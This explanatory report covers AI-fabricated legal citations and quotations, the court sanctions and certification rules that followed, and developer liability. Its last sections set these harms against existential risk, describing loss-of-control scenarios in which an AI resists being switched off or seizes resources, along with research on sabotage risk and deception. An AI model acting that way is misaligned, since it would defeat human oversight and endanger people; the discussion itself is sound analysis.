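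The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) annulled an arbitration award on 22 April and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Judge Martin Sheehan had no expert evidence that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had used AI, but inferred it from the award's nonexistent references. A Quebec court can't annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The centre challenging this award succeeded because the parties had agreed that an arbitrator they chose would decide the dispute, and Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated that job and failed to review the result. The centre may well lose again, because Quebec's Court of Appeal, as Sheehan noted, had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract.

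In August 2024 a company law tribunal in Mumbai cited six precedents when it opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's bank loan. The appeal tribunal confirmed the decision a year later and repeated the citations. At India's Supreme Court, a lawyer for one of Essel's suspended directors pointed out that the precedents were fake, and the judges checked each one. Three did not exist. The other three were real decisions, one of them cited under the wrong name, but they did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted.

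The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had never cited these authorities and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. If so, neither side could have checked them before the ruling. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions on 2 July 2026, 22 months after the first, and sent the case back without expressing a view on its merits.

The two courts disagree about how much false material should invalidate a decision. The Indian judges held that "even an iota" is enough, whether or not it affected the outcome. Sheehan weighed how serious the breach was and how much it probably influenced the award, and he did not rule out upholding awards with minor false references.

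The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check citations, and appeal courts don't have to guess what a tribunal would have decided without the fake cases. But it can harm a party who did nothing wrong. The bank lost a ruling in its favour even though the appeal tribunal had also relied on the actual wording of the guarantee. Sheehan's test seems fairer to a party in that position.

In a second Indian case, a property dispute, the parties who lost before a trial court in August 2025 allege that it relied on nonexistent judgments. The High Court warned about unverified AI content but upheld the trial court's decision on the merits, according to Supreme Today's *When AI Fakes Fooled a Court* (2026). Telangana Today (2026) reports that the Supreme Court then took up the matter as an institutional concern.

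The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that two American federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025), a law school intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting order contained invented quotations. A clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in public education.

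The state's lawyers reported errors in Wingate's order within two days. He replaced it, but the new version still cited a nonexistent appeals court decision, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month. Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court vacated Wingate's later injunction on 22 October 2026 and moved the case to another judge.

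Arrington (2026) points out in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the state can now enforce the law again while the case continues. The teachers, students and others who sued have lost the protection they had won, without a decision on whether the law is constitutional. The false material was only part of the reason. The appeals court also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent.

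Both judges changed their procedures. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that Wingate now requires a second review of every draft and a printed copy of every cited case. Trying to print a case would quickly reveal if it doesn't exist. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders.

### People whose names are used

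Wingate's first order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the lawsuit, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. A federal court record briefly showed them suing their own state. The order also cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court wrote, "may not even exist".

Judges and scholars can find their names on work they never wrote. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that false citations may harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on "bogus opinions". In Quebec, an arbitrator attributed a quotation on time limits to Frédéric Bachand, citing an article that nobody could find.

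People who are misquoted may have to check whether they ever said the words attributed to them. The CJR writer whom Vandermeersch misquoted spent "many minutes" looking for her supposed remark about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI summary directed her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject. After searching, she could say only that, as far as she could tell, she hadn't made the remark.

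She also mentions a class action that the journalist Julia Angwin was bringing against the writing-software company Grammarly. Angwin alleged that the company had used her name and those of dozens of other journalists to suggest that they were lending it their editing skills. The alleged harm would not depend on hallucination, so more accurate software would not remove it.

A reader who looks for a nonexistent novel attributed to Isabel Allende loses a few minutes. Someone who read the false Poilievre quotation in the New York Times may still believe he called the defectors "turncoats", because the correction came more than two weeks later.

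Such errors may also reduce trust in news, but the number of incidents doesn't measure by how much. Readers might trust one newspaper less, trust all of them less, or turn to outlets that correct mistakes openly. A fair test would compare similar readers who did and did not learn of an error, tracking both what they read afterwards and what they say in surveys.

### Whether false cases spread

Legal publishers briefly spread *Varghese*, the best-known fake case. Judge Castel had attached its text to his sanctions ruling with a warning against citing it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and LexisNexis initially loaded the full text into their databases, with working links to its citations. Within days they replaced the text with an image.

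By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling about a lawyer's misuse of AI. Courts had cited the real *Mata* decision more than 260 times. Both publishers now put warnings on rulings that discuss fake citations, although their software has sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same reference.

We can learn little from *Varghese* about what happens when nobody has noticed the fake. An unmarked fake in a judge's own reasoning looks like any other precedent. Westlaw's warning would be wrong for an order like Wingate's, because it attributes the unverified citations to a party or a lawyer and states that they are "not attributable to the Court".

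In documented examples, false citations have mostly spread within a single case. Leslie's citations moved from a brief into a judge's order, and the Indian appeal tribunal repeated the first tribunal's list. In the British extradition case, a barrister copied two false authorities from one document into another. Each person seems to have assumed that the previous one had checked the citations.

A model that searches court documents could spread false citations from one case to another. It may find a ruling that cites a nonexistent case and copy the citation accurately. An automatic checker could also mistake the ruling for evidence that the case exists. Publishers' warnings reduce this risk only if the model receives them along with the text.

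### People without lawyers

In the United States, 27% of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019 had at least one self-represented party, according to figures cited by Lou and Shin. In state courts, about three-quarters of the 20 million cases filed each year did. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. These people don't have the option of a careful lawyer, so for many the alternative to a chatbot is to write the document alone or not respond at all.

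People who draft legal claims without help are also at a disadvantage. Lou and Shin describe an experiment in which retired judges rated claims drafted by lay people below those drafted by lawyers from the same facts, without knowing who had written them. A model could help by putting the facts in order and explaining the procedure. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that AI had improved access to justice and was good for the law overall, despite the fake cases.

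Some of this help requires no citations. The Indian judgment discusses Garfield Law, an AI-driven firm that England's solicitors' regulator authorised in 2025. The firm has since won a county court claim for an unpaid fee. The regulator noted that the firm's system can't propose case law, which removes the most obvious way it could invent cases.

A chatbot could leave a self-represented person better off even if its error rate is fairly high. Suppose a tenant has a 10% chance of winning alone, a 15% chance with a chatbot's draft that has no false citations, and no chance with a draft that has one. Using the chatbot would still help on average if fewer than a third of its drafts contained a false citation. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out any penalty and the costs to the landlord and the court.

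Lou and Shin argue against assuming such a benefit, because legal tests of AI use questions that experts have already put in order. Real litigants may leave out a crucial fact or bury it in a long story. In one study of incomplete prompts, models filled in the missing information without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time. Lou and Shin also rewrote some law exam questions to resemble prompts from people without legal training. All three models they tested did worse on these, which suggests that people without legal training are most likely to get a bad answer, and they are also the least able to recognise it.

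Their argument shows that the benefit is unproven, but it may still exist. The most useful evidence would come from comparing the results of similar litigants with and without AI help, including any who would otherwise have missed a deadline. Until then, banning chatbots for self-represented litigants would be a mistake, because it would remove help with ordinary tasks along with the false citations.

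Judges' use of AI has prompted a similar debate. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors objected to Neals's ban and saw more to gain from using the technology. But judges have staff and research subscriptions, so they have far less excuse than a tenant for failing to check a citation.

### Errors nobody noticed

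Charlotin's list includes only errors that a court noticed, which limits how far its small total can support the view that courts catch most errors at modest cost. When the list had 206 entries, he told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more." He later took the view that there aren't many cases overall. Both views could be right, because the true number could be several times larger than the known total and still be a small share of all filings.

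Comparing the two publishers' lists would help only a little. In June 2026 LexisNexis had marked 889 American decisions and Westlaw 797. If, hypothetically, 700 decisions were on both lists and the publishers had found them independently, a standard method would estimate the total at 889 × 797 / 700, or about 1,012. But that total would include only published decisions that discuss such errors, and would leave out every filing in which neither the judge nor the opponent noticed one.

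Unnoticed errors in rulings matter most. Payne, the Quebec centre and the Indian director all had lawyers and a higher court that would hear them. A tenant who loses to an invented precedent may move out, and then nobody would have a reason to look up the case.

Researchers could measure this directly by checking every authority in a random sample of rulings. If they found no invented authorities in 300 rulings, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But in a court system that issued a million rulings a year, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 rulings with invented authorities.

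## Sanctions, rules and liability

Courts have used rules older than ChatGPT to punish lawyers for citing invented cases. These rules apply whether the false citation came from a model, a junior colleague or the lawyer's own mistaken memory.

### Duties that predate AI

In American federal courts, the main duty comes from Rule 11, which was at issue in *Mata*. The signer of a filing certifies only what they believe after a reasonable inquiry, so a mistake alone doesn't breach the rule. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a federal ruling of February 2026, Judge Failla repeated an appeals court's holding from two years earlier that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist.

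State professional rules add duties of competence and candour. The Texas Court of Appeals' *Rochon Eidsvig Rochon Hafer v. JGB Collateral* (2025) applied both duties to a lawyer whose brief cited nonexistent cases. Under an official comment on the competence rule, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The candour rule forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court. The judges accepted that she had not meant to deceive anyone, but she had not verified the citations and did not explain or correct them even after her opponent filed its brief. New York's version of the candour rule also covers a failure to correct an earlier false statement, so an innocent error can become a breach if the lawyer discovers it and does not correct it.

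In the leading English judgment, *Ayinde v. Haringey*, Sharp (2025) explains that barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court and must do competent work. Solicitors have similar duties and remain accountable for work that others do for them. Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must therefore check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments.

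The judgment covers two cases. In the first, a homeless man wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision about him. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, but the Act uses the word "may". When the council's solicitor could not find the cases, the law centre that had hired the barrister sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

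In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank did legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor put the results into a witness statement without checking them. Of 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to nonexistent cases. One of the fake cases was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application.

The trainee barrister denied using AI. Sharp thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it, both of which would be contempt of court. The trainee had suggested that she might instead have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were, but she offered no evidence. That explanation looks less far-fetched since the Crown Prosecution Service's fictitious case of 2026, which reportedly came from such a summary. Sharp decided against contempt proceedings, partly because of the trainee's inexperience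 and doubts about her supervision, and referred her to her regulator.

### From a warning to suspension

Courts can impose many penalties and often combine several. Most of the orders below come from Sharp's judgment and its appendix, or from UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The Maine order comes from Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026), and the Connecticut fine comes from Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*.

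| Penalty | Case | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism only | *Ex parte Lee*, Texas, 2023 | Noted the fake cases, but neither demanded an explanation nor reported the lawyer |
| Training | Federal court in Maine, 2026 | Ordered a course on AI and clear procedures at the firm |
| Fine | Federal court in Connecticut | $3,500 |
| Costs | *Ayinde*, England, 2025 | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre, paid to the council |
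| Struck brief | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2026 | Struck the plaintiffs' main briefing, then also dismissed their claims |
| Loss of the case | *Flycatcher*, New York, 2026 | Gave judgment against the lawyer's client |
| Referral | *Al-Haroun*, England, 2025 | Sent the solicitor's case to his regulator |
| Suspension | *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, Alabama, 2026 | Barred the lawyer from one federal district for three months |

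Fines have mostly stayed fairly small. About two and a half years after the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*, New York's first appellate ruling on the subject reached the same figure for fake citations. In 2026 another New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to Loudon (2026). (Sharp's appendix gives the *Mata* penalty as $5,000 each for two lawyers and their firm. It was a single joint penalty, which suggests how easily careful people misdescribe cases without any help from AI.)

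Orders to repay an opponent's legal fees can cost far more, because they depend on how many hours the opponent spent. In one Alabama case, the fees came to more than $55,000. In *Couvrette*, the lead lawyer had to pay about $80,000 of the fees for the struck briefing, and a local lawyer who had barely taken part had to pay the other 15%, or more than $14,000.

Some judges try to make the penalty useful to others. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that in Pennsylvania, one lawyer had to give $4,000 to a legal aid provider and another had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group. The Alabama judge who awarded $55,000 also ordered the lawyer to file the ruling in every case he handles for twelve months. That may hurt him more than the money, because every judge and opponent in those cases will know about it.

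English courts can go further in theory. Contempt carries up to two years in prison. Deliberately putting false material before a court to interfere with justice can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life. A barrister was once sentenced to 12 months for arranging for a fake authority to reach a court, but he acted deliberately and the case predates language models.

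### The client who lost

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a trademark suit by the toy company Flycatcher. In June 2025 he filed a motion to dismiss that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, sent him a list of the errors and gave him time to tell the judge himself. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check his next draft and falsely claimed that he had already notified the court.

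Failla ordered Feldman to explain. In his response, he invoked the scribes of the ancient library of Ashurbanipal and attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from an article on a law firm's website. While waiting for his hearing, he submitted another brief citing another nonexistent case. Failla found that only a few of his answers at the hearing were true.

Before ending a case as a punishment, judges in Failla's court generally consider five things: bad faith, harm to others, whether the conduct is part of a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected the problem, and whether it is likely to happen again. All five counted against Feldman. On 5 February 2026 Failla struck the motion and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defences. She also let MacMull apply for his legal fees, which appears to have led to the October 2026 order to pay nearly $39,000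 that Law360 reported.

The heaviest part of this penalty fell on the client. American law binds parties to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. To win, Affable would normally have to prove that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result. Failla considered lesser sanctions but concluded that they would not work on someone who had ignored every warning. But removing Feldman from the case, as the Alabama court did with the lawyer in *Rivera*, would also have stopped the fake citations, and Affable could have hired someone else.

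### The Ohio suspension

On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended the Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. According to Court News Ohio, a federal court told her to produce the cases or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three different cases and admitted using AI only when the judge asked.

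The federal court fined her $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. By then she owed more than $647,000 in judgments, including $625,000 to a couple who had sued her for malpractice over a roofing dispute. The fine for the fake cases was only about 1% of what she owed, so her suspension is weak evidence that four fake citations would end an otherwise good lawyer's career. The couple had won their suit but not received the money, which shows the limits of a malpractice suit as a remedy.

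### What makes courts harsher

The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* lists the usual factors in sanctions decisions, including the number of fake citations, whether the filer kept using them after a warning, how quickly the filer admitted the error, and the effect on the case. In the New York appeal that ended in a $5,000 penalty, counsel cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem, according to the association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

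Lying about fabricated citations makes sanctions more likely. A New York federal judge who raises the issue unprompted must find bad faith before imposing sanctions, as Judge Castel had to in *Mata*. Carelessness may not amount to bad faith if the lawyer tells the truth immediately, but a false explanation is good evidence of bad faith. Lying also makes everyone spend longer on the matter, which increases the fees.

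Lawyers who take responsibility for errors can avoid a fine. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The Connecticut lawyer also apologised and promised to check better in future, but the judge still found bad faith, although the fine was a modest $3,500.

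### Disclosure or certification

Some courts have responded by requiring people to disclose whether they used AI. Others require them to certify that the authorities they cite are real, however they found them.

Several Florida judicial circuits had issued their own orders requiring filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced these orders with a statewide rule from 15 June. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Local courts may no longer require disclosure of AI use.

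The Supreme Court of Texas proposed a similar rule in June. Under its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would represent that they had verified the filing, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The court expected the change to take effect on 1 October, but its *Rules Advisories* showed only the preliminary approval as of early September. The State Bar of California has proposed that its candour rule require lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, according to Demir.

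| | Florida | Texas proposal | Fifth Circuit proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer states | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | No generative AI was used, or a human reviewed its text for accuracy |
| Must mention AI | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome | In force since 15 June 2026 | Preliminary approval, 26 June 2026 | Not adopted |

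The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed its rule in 2023 and dropped it the following year.

Certification seems better than disclosure. Disclosure depends on people knowing that they used AI and admitting it, and someone who runs an ordinary web search may not realize that AI was involved. Disclosure also becomes less informative as more lawyers use research products with AI in them. If nearly every brief carries the same disclosure, judges can't use it to decide which briefs to check.

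The wording of the certificate also affects whether it covers real authorities that are misrepresented. Demir notes that in 933 of the 2,203 court matters Charlotin had listed in October 2026, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. The word "holdings" in the Texas proposal covers an invented holding, such as the false principle attributed to *Perconti* in Delaware, while an official comment excludes ordinary disagreements about what a case means. Florida's "accurately cited" could also cover invented holdings, or it could mean only that the name, volume and page are right.

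Both texts are stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Florida's signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only "to the best of" their knowledge, but they vouch without that qualification that the authorities exist. An honest lawyer deceived by a colleague would therefore still have made a false representation, and the judge would have to decide whether to punish it. The Texas proposal protects such a lawyer more. Judges must presume good faith and keep the penalty proportionate. Before they strike a filing, dismiss a case or hold someone in contempt, they must try a milder penalty or explain why it would not be enough.

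Federal courts still rely mainly on Rule 11 to address fake citations. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to AI-generated evidence, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The rule would not affect fake citations, because a precedent cited in a brief is not evidence.

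### Whether the old duties are enough

Critics argue that new rules would repeat duties lawyers already have. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the Fifth Circuit's proposal largely redundant and warned that it might lead to side disputes about AI and discourage its legitimate use. Castel likewise wrote in the 2023 *Mata v Avianca* sanctions order that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role".

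The critics are right about lawyers, since every lawyer punished in the cases above broke a duty that existed before ChatGPT. Another certificate would probably not have stopped Feldman, who ignored direct orders from a judge. Florida's rule is easier to defend because it replaced a confusing set of local requirements with a single shorter one.

A certificate could help people without lawyers more, since many have never heard of Rule 11. But in Florida, people make the representation automatically when they file a document, so a tenant who hasn't read the state's rules of judicial administration won't know she has made it. She would be more likely to see a plain sentence above the signature line, with a link to a free case database.

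Sharp found that guidance alone had failed to prevent misuse. She called on the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical measures, but did not propose a new duty. She warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had taken those measures. That at least puts pressure on the people who can change how a firm checks its work. But the Delaware firm whose lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee had a policy and a training course, so a court would need to ask what the firm actually does before it files a brief.

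### Whether sanctions deter

Penalties have become heavier since 2023, and the number of cases has also risen. UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases with AI-related errors in 2025, about 92 a quarter, and more than 220 in the first quarter of 2026. More people were using AI, and judges and opponents had learned to look for fake citations, so the number of cases could have risen even if each user had become more careful. The increase therefore doesn't show that sanctions are ineffective.

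The delay between a filing and its penalty makes the comparison harder. Feldman filed his first bad brief in June 2025, lost the case in February 2026 and apparently received the fee order in October. The decisions of early 2026 therefore mostly concern filings from 2025 or earlier, so the people who filed them could not have known about the heavy penalties of 2026.

The mix of filers gives a slightly better test of whether sanctions deter. Lawyers can lose their licences and are more likely to hear about sanctions than people who represent themselves, so if sanctions worked mainly on lawyers, the lawyers' share of cases should fall. Lawyers accounted for about 42% of the American cases on Charlotin's list in October 2025 and 40% a year later. That drop is at most a faint sign of deterrence, and it could also mean that AI use grew a little faster among people without lawyers.

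Fines may also deter less as models improve. Suppose that checking a brief takes $600 of a lawyer's time, that courts catch half of the briefs with false citations, and that the fine is $10,000. If 87% of unchecked briefs contain a false citation, the rate estimated for GPT-5.1 on a 30-citation brief, skipping the check costs $4,350 in expected fines. If better models reduce the rate to 1%, skipping the check costs $50. A lawyer who thought only about fines would then stop checking unless the fine exceeded $120,000.

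Real lawyers also care about their clients and reputations, so their incentive to check isn't that weak. Still, making checks cheaper would probably help more than continuing to raise fines. If software cut the cost of a check from $600 to $50, checking would be worthwhile even at the 1% rate.

Researchers could measure some of this in Florida by taking random samples of filings from before and after 15 June 2026, checking every citation, and comparing the change in errors with that in a state without a new rule. They would then count all the errors in those filings, including those no court noticed.

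### How newsrooms respond

Newspapers have no judge to fine them for an invented quotation, so editors mostly decide how to respond. They usually publish a correction, sometimes weeks late.

Several publishers have also dismissed or suspended the writer responsible. This may deter other writers, but it can leave the procedure unchanged.

Ars Technica went further and banned its reporters from using AI to extract quotations from source material, which is how the false quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh reached print. Like a disclosure rule in court, the ban depends on reporters knowing when AI is involved and obeying. Requiring someone to check every quotation against the recording or original text before publication would catch the same errors, as well as human ones. It would take longer, which is presumably why few newsrooms do it for every story.

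Editors have started using identity checks to catch invented authors. Business Insider tightened its verification after removing the Margaux Blanchard articles. A video call and a comparison of the byline with the name on the invoice take little effort and would expose many impostors. These checks would not catch a real freelancer who sends in invented quotations, so editors still need to contact some of the people quoted.

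### When a developer may be liable

So far, the person who filed or published the false text has usually faced the consequences. People have also tried to hold developers responsible, mostly through defamation law. A defamation claim generally requires a false statement of fact about someone, communicated to another person, with some degree of fault and usually some harm.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-news website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation. The output falsely described the lawsuit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl soon found that this was wrong and did not publish it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

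A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before trial, for three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and Riehl had the real documents. As a public figure, Walters had to show that OpenAI knew the output was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, but he had not shown even negligence. He also had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages, since the only reader did not believe the story.

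The ruling is narrow because a trial court in one state decided it, on facts unusually favorable to OpenAI. A private person whose customers believed a false answer would have a much better case. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, made that kind of claim when it sued Google in 2025. It alleged that Google's AI summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck also sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and they settled in August 2025 without a ruling on whether Meta was liable.

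Repeated complaints could make fault easier to prove. A developer can't predict every false statement a model might make about people, but it has a weaker excuse if someone reports a specific accusation and the model keeps repeating it. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued.

Developers might also argue that Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers a chatbot's answers. That argument looks weak when the model writes the false accusation itself, though it might be stronger when the model copies a false claim from a web page.

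Product liability is another possible route. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of a teenage user, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations. But American product liability law usually does not cover purely financial losses, such as a lawyer's fine for fake citations or a client's losses from a failed lawsuit. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it too covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data.

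A lawyer who sues an AI developer over a fabricated citation also faces the problem that checking the citation was the lawyer's own job. Courts have told lawyers this repeatedly since 2023, and the developer could quote those rulings in its defence. The best claim would probably be against a company that sold a research tool as free of hallucinations, because the buyer could point to a specific false promise. Even then, the judge who received the filing would expect someone to have looked up the case, so the promise would not excuse the lawyer.

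## How these harms differ from existential risk

A higher court can vacate a ruling that relies on invented cases, and a newspaper can correct a false quotation. After an existential catastrophe, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake, or nobody with the power to do so.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with early extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Kasirzadeh uses a version from the philosopher Toby Ord that is limited to humanity and covers extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

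Both definitions depend on permanence as well as size. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be one of the worst events in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove might be existential even if it killed few people.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date and doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so the signatories didn't have to agree on much else. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes the statement and cites a survey of machine learning researchers,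 published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI with human-level intelligence could lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

### Three proposed routes

The traditional argument for existential risk from AI is about losing control of a very capable system, and it relies on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as getting more resources and avoiding being switched off. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might kill people to stop them from turning it off, or to use the matter in their bodies. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that seizes the Earth's resources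 to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture.

People could misuse an AI that follows their instructions, for example to create a pathogen more infectious and deadly than natural ones. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether AI tools for drug discovery could help create toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. Pathogens are the more plausible existential threat because they reproduce and spread, while a nerve agent stays roughly where someone releases it.

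People could also lose their influence gradually. Businesses and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until people could no longer regain control of them. Each step might make sense for the organisation that took it, so there would be no obvious moment to object.

### Comparing the harms

| | False citations and stories | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
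| Severity | Usually lost time or money; at worst, a wrong ruling about someone's home or liberty | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's prospects |
| Reversibility | A correction or an appeal can usually undo the error | None, by definition |
| Frequency | Thousands of documented cases | None |
| Main evidence | Court decisions, published corrections, tests of models | Theoretical arguments, expert estimates, staged tests, smaller incidents |
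| Usual cause | A model's error that a person didn't check | A system with harmful aims, deliberate misuse, or a slow transfer of power |
| Who can repair it | Opponents, judges, editors, regulators | Possibly nobody |

The table simplifies the harm to individuals. A client deported after a badly argued appeal may never recover what he lost, but other people can learn from his case. Florida wrote its rule on citations after courts had seen hundreds of fake ones, but the rule can still protect everyone who files from now on.

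Protection against an existential catastrophe has to work the first time. Smaller accidents can help people prepare, but only if they resemble the catastrophe enough. A fabricated case in a legal brief has little in common with an AI takeover, so writing court rules on citations does little to prepare people to prevent one.

### Why case counts don't carry over

Risk sometimes means a probability multiplied by a cost. In Kasirzadeh's example, if a medical chatbot hallucinates wrong advice 1% of the time and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. Researchers could make a similar estimate for false citations, using a random sample of filings to estimate the probability and fee awards as a rough guide to the cost.

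Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of existential catastrophe by counting past cases, because there have been none, and their absence over a short period is weak evidence. ChatGPT has been public for four years. If each year carried the same independent probability p of an AI catastrophe, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)^4, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%. The record so far therefore rules out only the most extreme forecasts. It is even weaker evidence about extinction, because people can only observe a record in which they survived. The probability is also unlikely to stay constant while the models keep changing.

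Small differences between guesses about the chance of extinction also greatly change the expected number of deaths, and no one can tell from existing data which guesses are closer. With about eight billion people alive, a one in 1,000 chance corresponds to eight million expected deaths, and a one in 100,000 chance to 80,000.

If the number of cases on Charlotin's list of fabricated citations doubled, courts would have a stronger reason to pay for citation checkers. But the estimated chance of extinction from AI shouldn't change unless the new cases revealed something about how models acquire aims, gain power or resist correction.

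Companies therefore use other evidence to assess catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers misaligned actions, meaning actions that follow aims the developers did not intend, by the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. It puts the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published an internal review and an independent one by the evaluator METR alongside the report. The independent review is useful because a company has an interest in finding its own products safe. But readers still have to judge an argument instead of checking a rate, and the conclusion concerns models that are now more than a year old.

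### Falsehood without a goal

A false statement need not serve any goal. *Varghese* misled Schwartz, but a text predictor can produce such a citation just because one is likely at that point in the text. Deception normally requires a speaker who has reason to believe a statement is false and makes it anyway, to bring about something that depends on the listener believing it.

One way to tell ignorance from deception is to give the system the information it lacks. In the Thai law tests, models with a search tool almost stopped inventing statutes, which suggests that they had invented them through ignorance. Better information wouldn't stop a system that misstated the law in order to win. Another test is to remove anything the system could gain from the falsehood. A deceiver should then have no reason to continue, but a model that doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday will probably still invent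 one.

A 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* draws a similar distinction among AI failures in general. A failing system might systematically pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. A hot mess could still cause a terrible accident, for example in a power grid. But the usual loss-of-control scenarios require a system that keeps pursuing its aim when people try to stop it, which a hot mess is unlikely to do.

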